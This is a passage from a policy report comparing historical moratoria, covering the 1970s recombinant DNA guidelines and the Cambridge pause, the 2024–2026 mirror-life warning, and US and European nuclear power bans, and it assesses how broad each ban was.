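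This plan ended most of the pause. Biologists could now join animal virus DNA to plasmids if they used weakened bacteria and moderate containment. They still could not work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, work with toxin genes, or grow more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

### How the NIH guidelines matched safeguards to experiments

The NIH's new advisory committee turned the Asilomar report into detailed guidelines, which the agency's director, Donald Fredrickson, issued in June 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that every permitted experiment had two ratings, one for the laboratory (P1 to P4) and one for the bacteria and the DNA that carried the foreign genes into them (EK1 to EK3, for experiments using the K12 laboratory strain of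 *E. coli*).

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice in an ordinary laboratory |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments and no pipetting by mouth |
| P3 | Safety cabinets, controlled entry and lower air pressure than in the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated facility with air locks, showers and treatment of air and waste |
| EK1 | The ordinary K12 strain, which does not usually settle in the human gut |
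| EK2 | A modified system in which no more than about 1 in 100 million copies of a test gene survive outside special laboratory conditions |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

The simplest way for a biologist to copy genes from a bird was a "shotgun" experiment, which meant cutting up all the bird's DNA and putting the fragments into bacteria. The guidelines required P3 and EK2 for this because nobody knew what every fragment did, and some might have come from a virus that had infected the bird. If the biologist first purified one harmless fragment to at least 99 per cent, the requirement could drop to either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. P2 and EK1 were enough for a thoroughly studied colony of bacteria with good evidence that it carried no harmful genes.

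The same shotgun experiment with DNA from a monkey or a person needed P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3, because viruses and genes from primates are more likely to affect humans. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the first combination was available, and only at a few sites.

The guidelines also ruled out some experiments for the time being, including work with DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing microbes or with genes for very powerful toxins, and any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment. British guidelines from the same year did not specifically prohibit any experiments.

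The NIH guidelines do well on all but the first of the four tests of overbreadth. They covered any DNA that researchers joined outside a living cell, which was far broader than the two types of experiment in the Berg letter. But they required little where the risk looked low, researchers could get the requirements eased by producing evidence, and the NIH had to review the guidelines at least once a year.

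### The moratorium in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The warning also reached people who had not attended Asilomar. In 1976, Harvard University planned to renovate a laboratory in Cambridge for P3 work. Some of its own biology faculty objected, and the city council held a public hearing on June 23, the day the NIH announced its guidelines.

Cambridge Day (2026) recalls that the scientists' way of talking about risk was badly received. Councillors wanted to know whether there was "zero risk", and the scientists answered with probabilities. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, imagined "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". After Vietnam, Watergate and the Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, many people were unwilling to take institutions at their word.

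Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for private companies, thinks the scientists' willingness to pause made matters worse. Neer says people took it as an admission of guilt because they assumed scientists would not accept limits on harmless work. This is one person's memory after fifty years, but it fits the Innsbruck experiment on mobile phone masts, in which people seemed to treat a precaution as a sign of danger.

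On July 7 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* says it covered only experiments at P3 and P4, while The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* says it covered all recombinant DNA research. The narrower version is more likely, because the city asked its review board to examine P3 work specifically. The council later extended the moratorium, by three months in some accounts and four in others. It ended on February 7, 1977, seven months after the first vote, when the council passed an ordinance.

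The choice of reviewers probably helped. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), city manager James Sullivan rejected a board of supporters and opponents because they would fight over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of experts, since the scientists were the ones disagreeing and had a personal interest in the result. He chose residents instead, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a physician. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. In December they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some local additions.

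The council agreed 9–0. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for the ordinance. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) created a city biohazards committee and set fines of $200 a day. It was stricter than the NIH's rules in two ways. It required all P3 work to use EK2 bacteria or better, so the biologist with the purified bird DNA lost one of the two easier options. It also banned any work that the NIH rated as more hazardous than P3 with EK2, including shotgun experiments with primate DNA. The ban had no end date, but the new committee could recommend changes as federal rules developed.

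So the warning did contribute to a halt. Without the biologists' own danger ratings, a building project at Harvard would hardly have filled City Hall. The halt stayed short partly because the council had set an end date and assigned a named group to answer a particular question. The NIH had also just published rules that the city could copy, so councillors who distrusted Harvard had an option besides banning the research or trusting the university. In the expected-loss calculation, the board and the local inspectors raised people's confidence that a rule would work.

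The halt still had drawbacks. The biologist Tom Maniatis moved to Cold Spring Harbor, in New York State, because of the dispute, according to Gizmodo. Cambridge Day reports that eight other cities and two states later passed their own laws. Biotechnology eventually thrived in Cambridge, where 130 companies now hold permits for biological research. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, says that clear local oversight helped attract Biogen, an early genetic engineering company. Lipson is not a neutral judge, and Harvard and MIT would have drawn such companies anyway, but the ordinance evidently did not drive the industry out.

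### Why the federal bills failed and the guidelines became looser

The NIH guidelines applied to researchers who took NIH money, and several other federal agencies adopted them, but compliance was voluntary for private companies. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered bills to bring everyone under federal rules. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a separate national commission to regulate the research, while other members preferred to extend the NIH guidelines by law.

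Much of the argument was about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Harvard badly wanted federal control after its quarrel with Cambridge, and by June 1978 the House bill had become a compromise on that question. Many biologists lobbied against strong legislation, and Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in 1977 as new evidence made the danger look smaller. None of the bills passed. The main ones would have put graded safety rules into law, so they would not have imposed a broad ban even if they had passed.

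The new evidence also explains why the NIH relaxed its guidelines. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA could not turn the K12 strain into an epidemic microbe. Biologists also found that bacteria exchange DNA with other organisms in nature more readily than they had assumed, which made doing so in the laboratory seem less strange. The NIH issued looser guidelines at the end of 1978 and loosened them again in the following years. A later version of its *Appendix I. Biological Containment* lists only two levels of biological containment, down from three.

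The guidelines' first requirements were deliberately strict because nobody could estimate the risk, and they were meant to change when substantial evidence arrived. Because a research agency had issued them as guidelines, it could change them without a vote in Congress. That flexibility might have worried people if the evidence had pointed to greater danger, since the same agency paid for much of the research.

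### What the critics said

Some of the sharpest criticism came from James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure who had signed the Berg letter. He soon decided that the letter had been a mistake and spoke out against the rules that followed. On this view, the scientists had frightened the public about a danger for which they had no evidence, then spent years and a good deal of money reassuring it.

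Recombinant DNA has caused no known public health crisis anywhere, according to Cambridge Day. That could mean that the precautions worked or that there was never much to prevent, and the later evidence about K12 favours the second explanation for most of the early experiments. Talbot, an NIH official, still called the risks "hypothetical" in 1983. But nobody had the K12 evidence in 1974, and the letter delayed only two types of experiment, most of them for less than a year. Watson's objection is stronger against the 1976 rules, which required expensive laboratories for a lot of work that turned out to be harmless.

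Others complained that Asilomar had been too narrow. The summary statement is almost entirely about accidents and does not discuss whether somebody might use the technique to make weapons, or whether people should alter living things at all. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was running a secret biological weapons programme at the time. Berg later replied that there was too little time at Asilomar, that such applications were still speculative, and that public health was the more urgent problem. A narrow agenda does make agreement easier, and if the conference had tried to settle the ethics of genetic engineering in a few days, it probably would not have agreed on anything.

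The complaint about the public is harder to answer, because a few lawyers and journalists attended but nobody represented the people who lived near the laboratories. The scientists decided what counted as acceptable risk, and residents of Cambridge later wanted a say. When they got one, they chose nearly the same rules. This suggests that the scientists would have given up little by asking residents earlier, although the result might have been different in a city with no research universities to lose.

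### Mirror life

Fifty years after the Berg letter, another group of biologists asked their colleagues not to make mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life almost always uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years.

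Natural defences might not recognize a mirror bacterium. Immune systems, antibiotics, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria mostly work by binding to molecules of the usual form. The bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and crops and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

The concern came partly from outside the field. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes traces it to the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, which in 2019 began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including mirror life. That year, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards such a cell, told The New York Times (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly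 cool". She gave up the work and became the warning's first author.

In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other researchers published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. They wrote that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They called for an end to research with that goal, for funders to refuse to support it, and for a wider discussion with governments and the public. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) noted that scientists were probably at least a decade from being able to make such organisms. The researchers saw this as a chance "to consider and preempt risks before they are realised", as quoted by the campaign group GMWatch.

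Some researchers in the field doubt the warning about mirror life. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that Perrin also complained that the warning included too little about what immune systems and existing drugs could do. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that Zhu and others think it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research.

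Researchers can test some of this without making anything dangerous. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) describes computer simulations in which few existing antibiotics seemed likely to work, and says the evidence on immune systems is less certain. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for experiments on both questions.

### What had happened by late 2026

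Funders acted first. Several in the United States, including Renaissance Philanthropy in November 2025, said that they would not pay for research aimed at mirror organisms. UKRI, the British government's research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

Scientific bodies mostly issued statements and held meetings. Participants at a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The US National Academies held a workshop and published its proceedings in 2026. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing.

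Governments had done much less. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders as a possible first step toward government rules. In July 2026, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urged the United States to start work on legislation and treaties because both take so long. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, with members from China, the United States and many other countries, was still drafting its recommendations in November. In the middle of that month, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) was still explaining the basic science to officials.

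The NIH issued its guidelines 23 months after the Berg letter, but no comparable rules existed 23 months after the mirror life warning. Part of the reason is that biologists were already joining DNA in 1974, which made rules more urgent, and one agency paid for much of their work. No one is known to be building a mirror cell now, and a halt agreed in one country would not bind the others.

The two warnings also call for different kinds of rule. Graded containment suited recombinant DNA because most experiments carried little risk and researchers could learn from the safer ones. In their July strategy, Kalra and colleagues argue that researchers could not learn this way with mirror life, because the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible. If they are right, a complete ban on making mirror organisms would not be overbroad, even though it would forbid the work under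 any safety measures. It would also block little useful work at present. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote a later warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse.

The hard part is deciding how far short of a living mirror cell the ban should begin. Many biologists regard the mirror ribosome, which would let a mirror cell build its own proteins, as the most important step on the way. It could also make mirror drugs much easier to manufacture. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would rather nobody built one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Oehm wants the ban to begin well before the final step, because a rule that stops only the last experiment leaves no room for error. An earlier starting point makes the ban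 safer, but it also prohibits more work that the warning did not describe as dangerous.

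## Insiders who contradicted official reassurance: nuclear power in the United States

Paul Berg's committee told the public about a danger that few people outside biology had heard of, whereas the American nuclear industry and its regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), kept their more worrying calculations private during the 1950s and 1960s. They admitted that a catastrophic accident was possible but insisted that it was very unlikely. Chauncey Starr, who ran the reactor company Atomics International, suggested in the early 1960s that an atomic plant might be "150,000 times safer" than the routine operation of a fossil fuel plant. The industry's trade association later argued that nobody needed to research extreme accidents because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur", according to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

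### The accident study that the AEC withheld

Companies would not build reactors unless the government shared the cost of a possible disaster. In 1957, Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government coverage to the $60 million that private insurers would offer. A congressional committee asked the AEC how bad an accident could be, and the AEC had Brookhaven National Laboratory study the question. Brookhaven's report, WASH-740, estimated that the worst case could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress passed the law anyway, with little debate.

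The act was due to expire in 1967. In 1964, Representative Chet Holifield casually asked the AEC to update the study before Congress considered an extension, according to *Containing the Atom*, an official history of nuclear regulation (Walker, 1992). Some officials expected better results because engineers had added safety systems, but reactors had also grown and contained more radioactive material. The Brookhaven team assumed that the core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor melted, the safety systems failed and a large hole opened in the containment building. Such an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause $17 billion of damage. One estimate put the deaths at 45,000, although the team soon decided to leave casualties out of the update.

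The AEC wanted a reassuring probability to set beside these figures. It hired the Planning Research Corporation, which examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation and was 95 per cent certain that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor per year. This limit sounds alarming mainly because the record was so short. If the chance were 1 in 500, the probability of operating for 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be (1 − 1/500)^1500, or about 5 per cent. The firm thought the true risk was smaller but had too little data to show it.

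Frightening figures would help the AEC's opponents, including the coal industry, but reassuring ones would suggest that reactor owners did not need government insurance. Industry representatives saw the drafts and urged the AEC not to publish them. Commissioner John Palfrey complained to colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations, but too large for the manufacturers to bear. In June 1965 the AEC sent Congress a two-page letter admitting that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study, but gave no numbers. When the anti-nuclear campaigner David Pesonen asked for the new study, Palfrey replied that no new report was "in existence or contemplated". In *The Nation*, Pesonen accused the AEC of suppressing the study.

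Walker thinks the AEC had sound reasons to fear misuse of the figures, but calls its decision to withhold them "inept as well as ill-advised", because too many people knew about the work. The AEC released the update in 1973, after a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue. By then the public could object to the concealment as well as to the estimate of 45,000 deaths.

### The cooling hearings

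A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to flood the core before it melts. The AEC had long relied on the containment building to hold in any radioactivity if the cooling system failed. But in 1966, experts realized that the molten core of a large reactor might burn through its steel vessel and then breach the containment. They jokingly called this "the China syndrome." The AEC responded partly by demanding more reliable cooling systems, so public safety came to depend heavily on whether those systems worked.

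In January 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opened hearings on how well reactors' emergency cooling systems had to perform. The participants included the AEC's staff, all four American reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities and an alliance of 60 citizens' groups (Ford and Kendall 1974). The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, advised the citizens' groups on technical questions. Some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared the critics' doubts about the cooling standards, though not their more alarming language. Opponents accused the agency of silencing a staff member who disagreed with it. Wellock writes that the AEC came across as a zealous promoter of nuclear power with little commitment to safety.

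The hearings ended in July 1973, and in December the AEC issued a targeted rule that set new requirements for cooling systems. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, had asked for a much broader measure, which was to shut down twenty plants or cut their power. The AEC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal (*Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). Congress had meanwhile abolished the AEC and moved safety regulation to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which, unlike the AEC, did not also have to promote the industry.

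### WASH-1400 and the one-in-a-million accident

The AEC had also asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to calculate how likely a serious accident was. Its leaders hoped the result would "bury" WASH-740. Rasmussen's team could not estimate the odds by counting past disasters, so it used fault trees, diagrams that break an accident into the failures that would have to happen together. For example, if a reactor has two cooling pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables both pumps, the total rises to about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of the danger comes from the fire.

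Analysts who overlooked such common causes could greatly underestimate the odds of failure. General Electric had put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down during a routine disturbance at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, told superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

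| Estimate | What it measured | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| WASH-740, 1957 | A catastrophic accident, by expert judgement | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion |
| Planning Research Corporation, 1965 | The upper limit for a catastrophe, from operating data | 1 in 500 |
| Rasmussen's rough estimate, 1973 | A core melt with serious effects on health | 1 in a million |
| Draft of WASH-1400, 1974 | A core melt of any kind | 1 in 17,000 |

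Rasmussen's rough estimate persuaded the last doubtful commissioner to let the full study go ahead. The full study then found that core melts were much more likely than most of the industry had assumed. It put the chance at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, which meant a core melt about every 17 years with the 1,000 reactors that planners had in mind at the time. The draft was still reassuring in one respect, because it found that most core melts would harm few people.

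Critics attacked the final version of WASH-1400 in 1975 for flawed calculations, incomplete data and too little outside review. They objected especially to a summary that compared reactor accidents, whose probabilities were very uncertain, with well-documented risks such as air travel. The NRC rejected part of the study in 1979. Engineers later valued the study, though, because it had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers shortly before both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. The AEC had wanted to publicize what it already believed, but the study found that a core melt was more likely than one in a million.

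### Three engineers resign

Most of this doubt stayed inside government and industry until someone forced its disclosure. On February 2, 1976, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, three managers in General Electric's nuclear division, made their doubts public by resigning and telling the press that they would campaign for Proposition 15, a measure on California's June ballot that would restrict nuclear power.

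Minor (1976) wrote in a resignation letter that reactors, the fuel cycle and waste storage "are not safe", and that the industry could not prevent major accidents or sabotage. Minor also warned of terrorism and of waste that would endanger "thousands of generations", and accused the industry of trying to "confuse and whitewash the issues" in its campaign against the ballot measure. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama the previous March had shaken Minor's confidence in safety systems. American plans to sell reactors abroad and India's test of an atomic bomb had also upset all three engineers.

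General Electric replied that the engineers had never told management of any broad concern about nuclear power, but the engineers said they had raised their doubts with superiors. Time's *The San Jose Three* reported that nobody questioned their sincerity, but that they offered no new arguments. Some scientists suspected they had timed the announcement for political effect. All three engineers belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a California group that taught reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes might have "sensitized" them to the hazards.

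The engineers resigned on grounds of conscience, the kind of developer warning that Kasperson and colleagues expected to be especially powerful. But they joined a campaign that already had its measure on the ballot, so they cannot have started the push for a ban.

### Proposition 15 and the law that replaced it

Proposition 15 targeted the federal cap on nuclear operators' liability, which WASH-740 had been used to support. Unless operators gave up the cap and guaranteed full compensation, the measure would have stopped construction of new plants after one year and limited existing ones to 60 per cent of their licensed power. After five years, existing plants would have had to cut their output by a further 10 per cent each year unless two-thirds of the legislature confirmed that safety and waste systems worked. The two-thirds rule would have allowed opponents of nuclear power to close working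 plants without winning a majority.

Voters rejected the measure on June 8 by 67.5 per cent to 32.5 per cent, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. The resignations may have narrowed the margin, but the measure still lost by 35 percentage points.

Legislators had already passed a milder package as an alternative, which would take effect only if Proposition 15 failed. It left existing reactors alone. One provision requires the state's energy commission to check, plant by plant, that each new reactor will have enough room to store its used fuel. The more important one is a conditional ban, which stops the commission from approving any new reactor until a method exists for permanently disposing of high-level waste. As set out in California Public Resources Code's *Section 25524.2* (2019), a utility can build again only after several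 steps:

1. The federal government approves a demonstrated technology for permanent disposal.
2. The state energy commission finds that this has happened and reports its reasons to the legislature.
3. The legislature has 100 legislative days to object, and a majority in either house is enough to send the finding back.
4. If the commission stands by its finding, the legislature has another 100 days, but can now stop it only by passing a statute through both houses.

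The ban lasts until the federal government approves a technology for permanent waste disposal. The law explicitly does not require the facilities to be available yet, though people often describe it as a ban until the country has a permanent waste site. The federal government has not approved a disposal technology in fifty years.

The ban is no broader than Minor's warning, which covered the whole industry, but it does badly on the other three tests of overbreadth. It treats all new designs alike, regardless of how much waste they would produce, and has no end date or scheduled review. The ban allows for permission, but a utility cannot get it by making a safer reactor, because the federal government must take the decisive step.

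### Why the Supreme Court upheld the ban

Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave nuclear regulation to the federal government and so ruled out a state ban. The Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously in 1983. About thirty states had filed briefs supporting California. Many of these states had no ban of their own, which suggests that they cared more about keeping their power over utilities than about stopping reactors.

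In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), Justice Byron White wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety. States kept their traditional authority over whether they needed a power plant, what kind it should be and what it would cost. Federal law therefore barred a state from stopping construction because it thought reactors unsafe, but the state could still refuse them as a bad investment.

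California said its reason was economic. Used fuel was piling up in storage pools at the reactors, and with no permanent place to send it, a utility might face unpredictable costs or have to shut down a plant when its pool was full. A legislative committee had described the waste problem as "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". But the utilities pointed out that the law had grown out of Proposition 15, which was openly about safety. White declined to investigate the legislators' motives, because different legislators vote for different reasons and because a state could block reactors one at a time on economic grounds anyway. He also saw no conflict with the NRC's decision to keep licensing plants, since a licence meant only that a reactor was safe enough to build, not that it was worth building.

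Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but thought that states could also ban new reactors out of concern for safety.

Under this division of power, California could not order stronger cooling systems or better fire protection, because those would have been safety regulations. By 1972, federal courts had struck down Minnesota's own limits on radioactive discharges from reactors. A state legislature that distrusted federal regulators could not lawfully write a targeted safety rule, but it could stop every new plant by giving an economic reason. Some of the breadth of California's law therefore comes from these legal limits rather than from the engineers' warnings.

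Other states adopted similar conditions. Oregon requires both a federal waste repository and a statewide vote. Wisconsin, Kentucky and Illinois tied new plants to progress on waste disposal. Rhode Island restricted reactors before California did, in 1974, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which groups the state laws into four kinds: outright bans, waste conditions, requirements for legislative approval, and requirements for approval by referendum.

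### How much the bans mattered

The ban stopped projects in California. A federal trial court found that the ban made further spending on nuclear plants "an unreasonable risk", and that the utilities would revive their plans if they won the case. Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one project before filing the first notice with the state. A plant took 12 to 14 years to plan and build, so a company would have been risking money for more than a decade on a federal decision about waste.

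State bans explain much less of the national decline. Canary Media counts at least 16 states that restricted new plants a decade ago. About two-thirds of states therefore had no such law, yet utilities in those states also stopped starting new reactors. In 1973 the AEC predicted that nuclear power would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but the actual share was about 20 per cent.

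AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) notes that utilities had cancelled many planned plants and safety rules were becoming stricter before March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. People often date the decline to that accident, which released some radioactive gas and iodine, but the harm to health was too small to measure. The earliest state restrictions also came before the accident, although Canary Media describes the restrictions as its legacy. Rhode Island and California acted years earlier, and R Street Institute's *State and Local Permitting Restrictions on Nuclear Power* dates Hawaii's restriction to 1978.

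Utilities had other reasons to cancel reactors. Before the 1973 oil crisis, Americans' use of electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year, fast enough to double in a decade. It grew less than half as fast over the next ten years, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. Borrowing also became much more expensive, which raised the cost of building plants that would earn nothing until they were finished.

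An example with invented numbers shows how interest and delay combine. If a utility borrows $1 billion in equal yearly instalments over six years of construction at 5 per cent interest, it owes about $1.13 billion at the end. Doubling the interest rate raises the debt to $1.29 billion, doubling the construction time instead raises it to $1.33 billion, and doubling both raises it to $1.78 billion. So if a new safety rule delays a plant while interest rates are high, nobody can neatly divide the extra cost between the regulator and the lender.

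Regulation added to the cost. The AEC's draft design criteria for reactors grew from about two dozen in 1965 to 70 in 1967, and the cooling hearings led to further requirements. This is the regulatory "ratchet" that AI Impacts describes. But much of the tightening in the 1960s resulted from what engineers had discovered about larger reactors, and it came years before the General Electric resignations.

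Studies of construction costs suggest that regulation is only part of the explanation. In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues found that more than half of the rise in American plant costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. At recent plants, workers' productivity was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

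Regulation may still have caused some of the soft costs, since a rule that changes halfway through construction can leave workers idle or make them redo finished work. Steep cost increases were also not inevitable. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared 349 reactors in seven countries in 2016 and found much milder increases in many places outside the United States, and falling costs in some countries and periods. American rules, management and construction practices must therefore explain a good deal of the difference. State bans probably mattered most where a utility still wanted to build, as in California, and there were fewer such utilities every year.

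### States change their minds

By the 2020s, electricity demand was rising again and many states wanted power that did not emit carbon. The U.S. Department of Energy lists four full repeals between 2016 and 2022. Illinois lifted the last part of its ban at the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*, and New Jersey followed in April. The table combines these changes with a list that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, supplied for World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*.

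| Position in 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Repealed | Wisconsin (2016), Kentucky (2017), Montana (2021), West Virginia (2022), Illinois and New Jersey (both completed in 2026) |
| Partly lifted | Connecticut, which eased its rules for small reactors, and New York, where a moratorium remains in parts of Long Island |
| Long-standing moratorium still listed in the spring | California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont |

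The remaining laws vary in strictness. Rhode Island and Vermont require legislative approval for a new plant, which a determined government could get in one session. Rhode Island also lets its utilities buy nuclear power from neighbouring states. The Energy Department describes Minnesota's law as an outright ban, though the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101* links it to the lack of a federal waste site.

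New Jersey dropped a condition in its coastal planning law that had required an NRC-approved method of waste disposal, which no developer could supply. Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026) explains that state officials can now approve a plant if it stores its waste safely and complies with NRC rules. This turned a conditional ban into something closer to a targeted rule, because a company can satisfy the new requirement itself. World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026) reports that the state went further in July and set up a competition to buy at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear capacity.

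Democratic politicians, whose party had long been more sceptical of nuclear power than Republicans, led several of these changes. Tomich (2026), in *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch*, attributes their interest to surging demand and shrinking federal support for renewable energy. But a Hawaiian study concluded in December 2025 that the state should keep its moratorium. New York Governor Kathy Hochul raised her state's nuclear target from 1 gigawatt to 5, while the chair of the state senate's energy committee planned to propose a new two-year moratorium.

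California has moved more slowly. Its legislature passed a bill in August 2026 to study whether to lift part of the ban, according to *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026). Lawmakers there now worry less about used fuel than about meeting the state's goal of getting all its electricity from clean sources by 2045.

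## Accidents, referendums and coalitions: nuclear phase-outs in Europe

California's voters rejected restrictions on the state's existing reactors in 1976, but two years later Austria's voted against starting up a finished reactor. Over the next few decades, Sweden, Italy and Germany also decided to give up nuclear power, while France, Finland and the United Kingdom kept it and approved new plants.

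The governments of all these countries knew about the same two disasters. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, blew up during a safety test and spread fallout over much of Europe. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid, a tsunami flooded its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. These countries' laws differ too much for alarming information alone to explain what their governments did.

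### Austria votes on a finished reactor

Austria's parliament had unanimously backed building a nuclear plant, and construction began in 1972 at Zwentendorf, about 30 kilometres up the Danube from Vienna. In 1976 the government started a campaign to teach people about the benefits and safety of nuclear power, which set off a public argument. Large demonstrations followed in 1977. Opponents included conservative heritage groups, left-wing activists and some technical specialists, while the government and the companies building the plant reassured the public.

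On November 5, 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, voters decided whether a law on the peaceful use of nuclear power, which would have let Zwentendorf start up, should take effect. "No" won by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709, or 50.47 per cent. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if the law was rejected, which gave the government's opponents a reason to vote "no" whatever they thought of nuclear power. The margin was so small that their votes may have decided the result. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election.

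In December 1978, Austria's parliament banned the use of nuclear fission for energy supply. Voters had rejected a law written mainly for one power station, but the ban covered every future reactor as well. Some politicians kept trying to reverse it. The Chernobyl accident, which came after the ban, helped preserve it by making those efforts hopeless. In 1999, Austria put the ban into its constitution.

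### Sweden's three ways to vote for a phase-out

In Sweden, one of the early warnings came from the physicist Hannes Alfvén, a Nobel laureate who helped persuade the Centre Party to oppose nuclear power in the 1970s. The party's leader became prime minister in 1976. The Social Democrats resisted a referendum until the Three Mile Island accident. The vote took place on March 23, 1980, and offered three options.

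| Option | What it proposed | Share of ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finish the reactors under construction, run up to 12, and phase them out as the need for electricity allowed | 18.9% |
| 2 | The same, with more energy saving and public ownership of major power plants | 39.1% |
| 3 | Build no more, and close the six operating reactors within ten years | 38.7% |

Sweden's 1980 referendum gave voters no option to keep nuclear power indefinitely. Almost 97 per cent of voters therefore nominally chose a phase-out, but 58 per cent had picked an option that allowed the number of reactors to double first. The referendum was advisory, and parliament had to decide what the result meant before setting 2010 as the end date for nuclear power.

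After Chernobyl, Sweden's parliament went further and passed a 1987 amendment that made it illegal to draw up plans, estimate costs or order equipment for a new reactor in the country. Critics called this the "thought ban". It is one of the clearest examples of an overbroad law in the history of nuclear power, because drawing up plans poses no radiation risk. Parliament repealed it in 2006.

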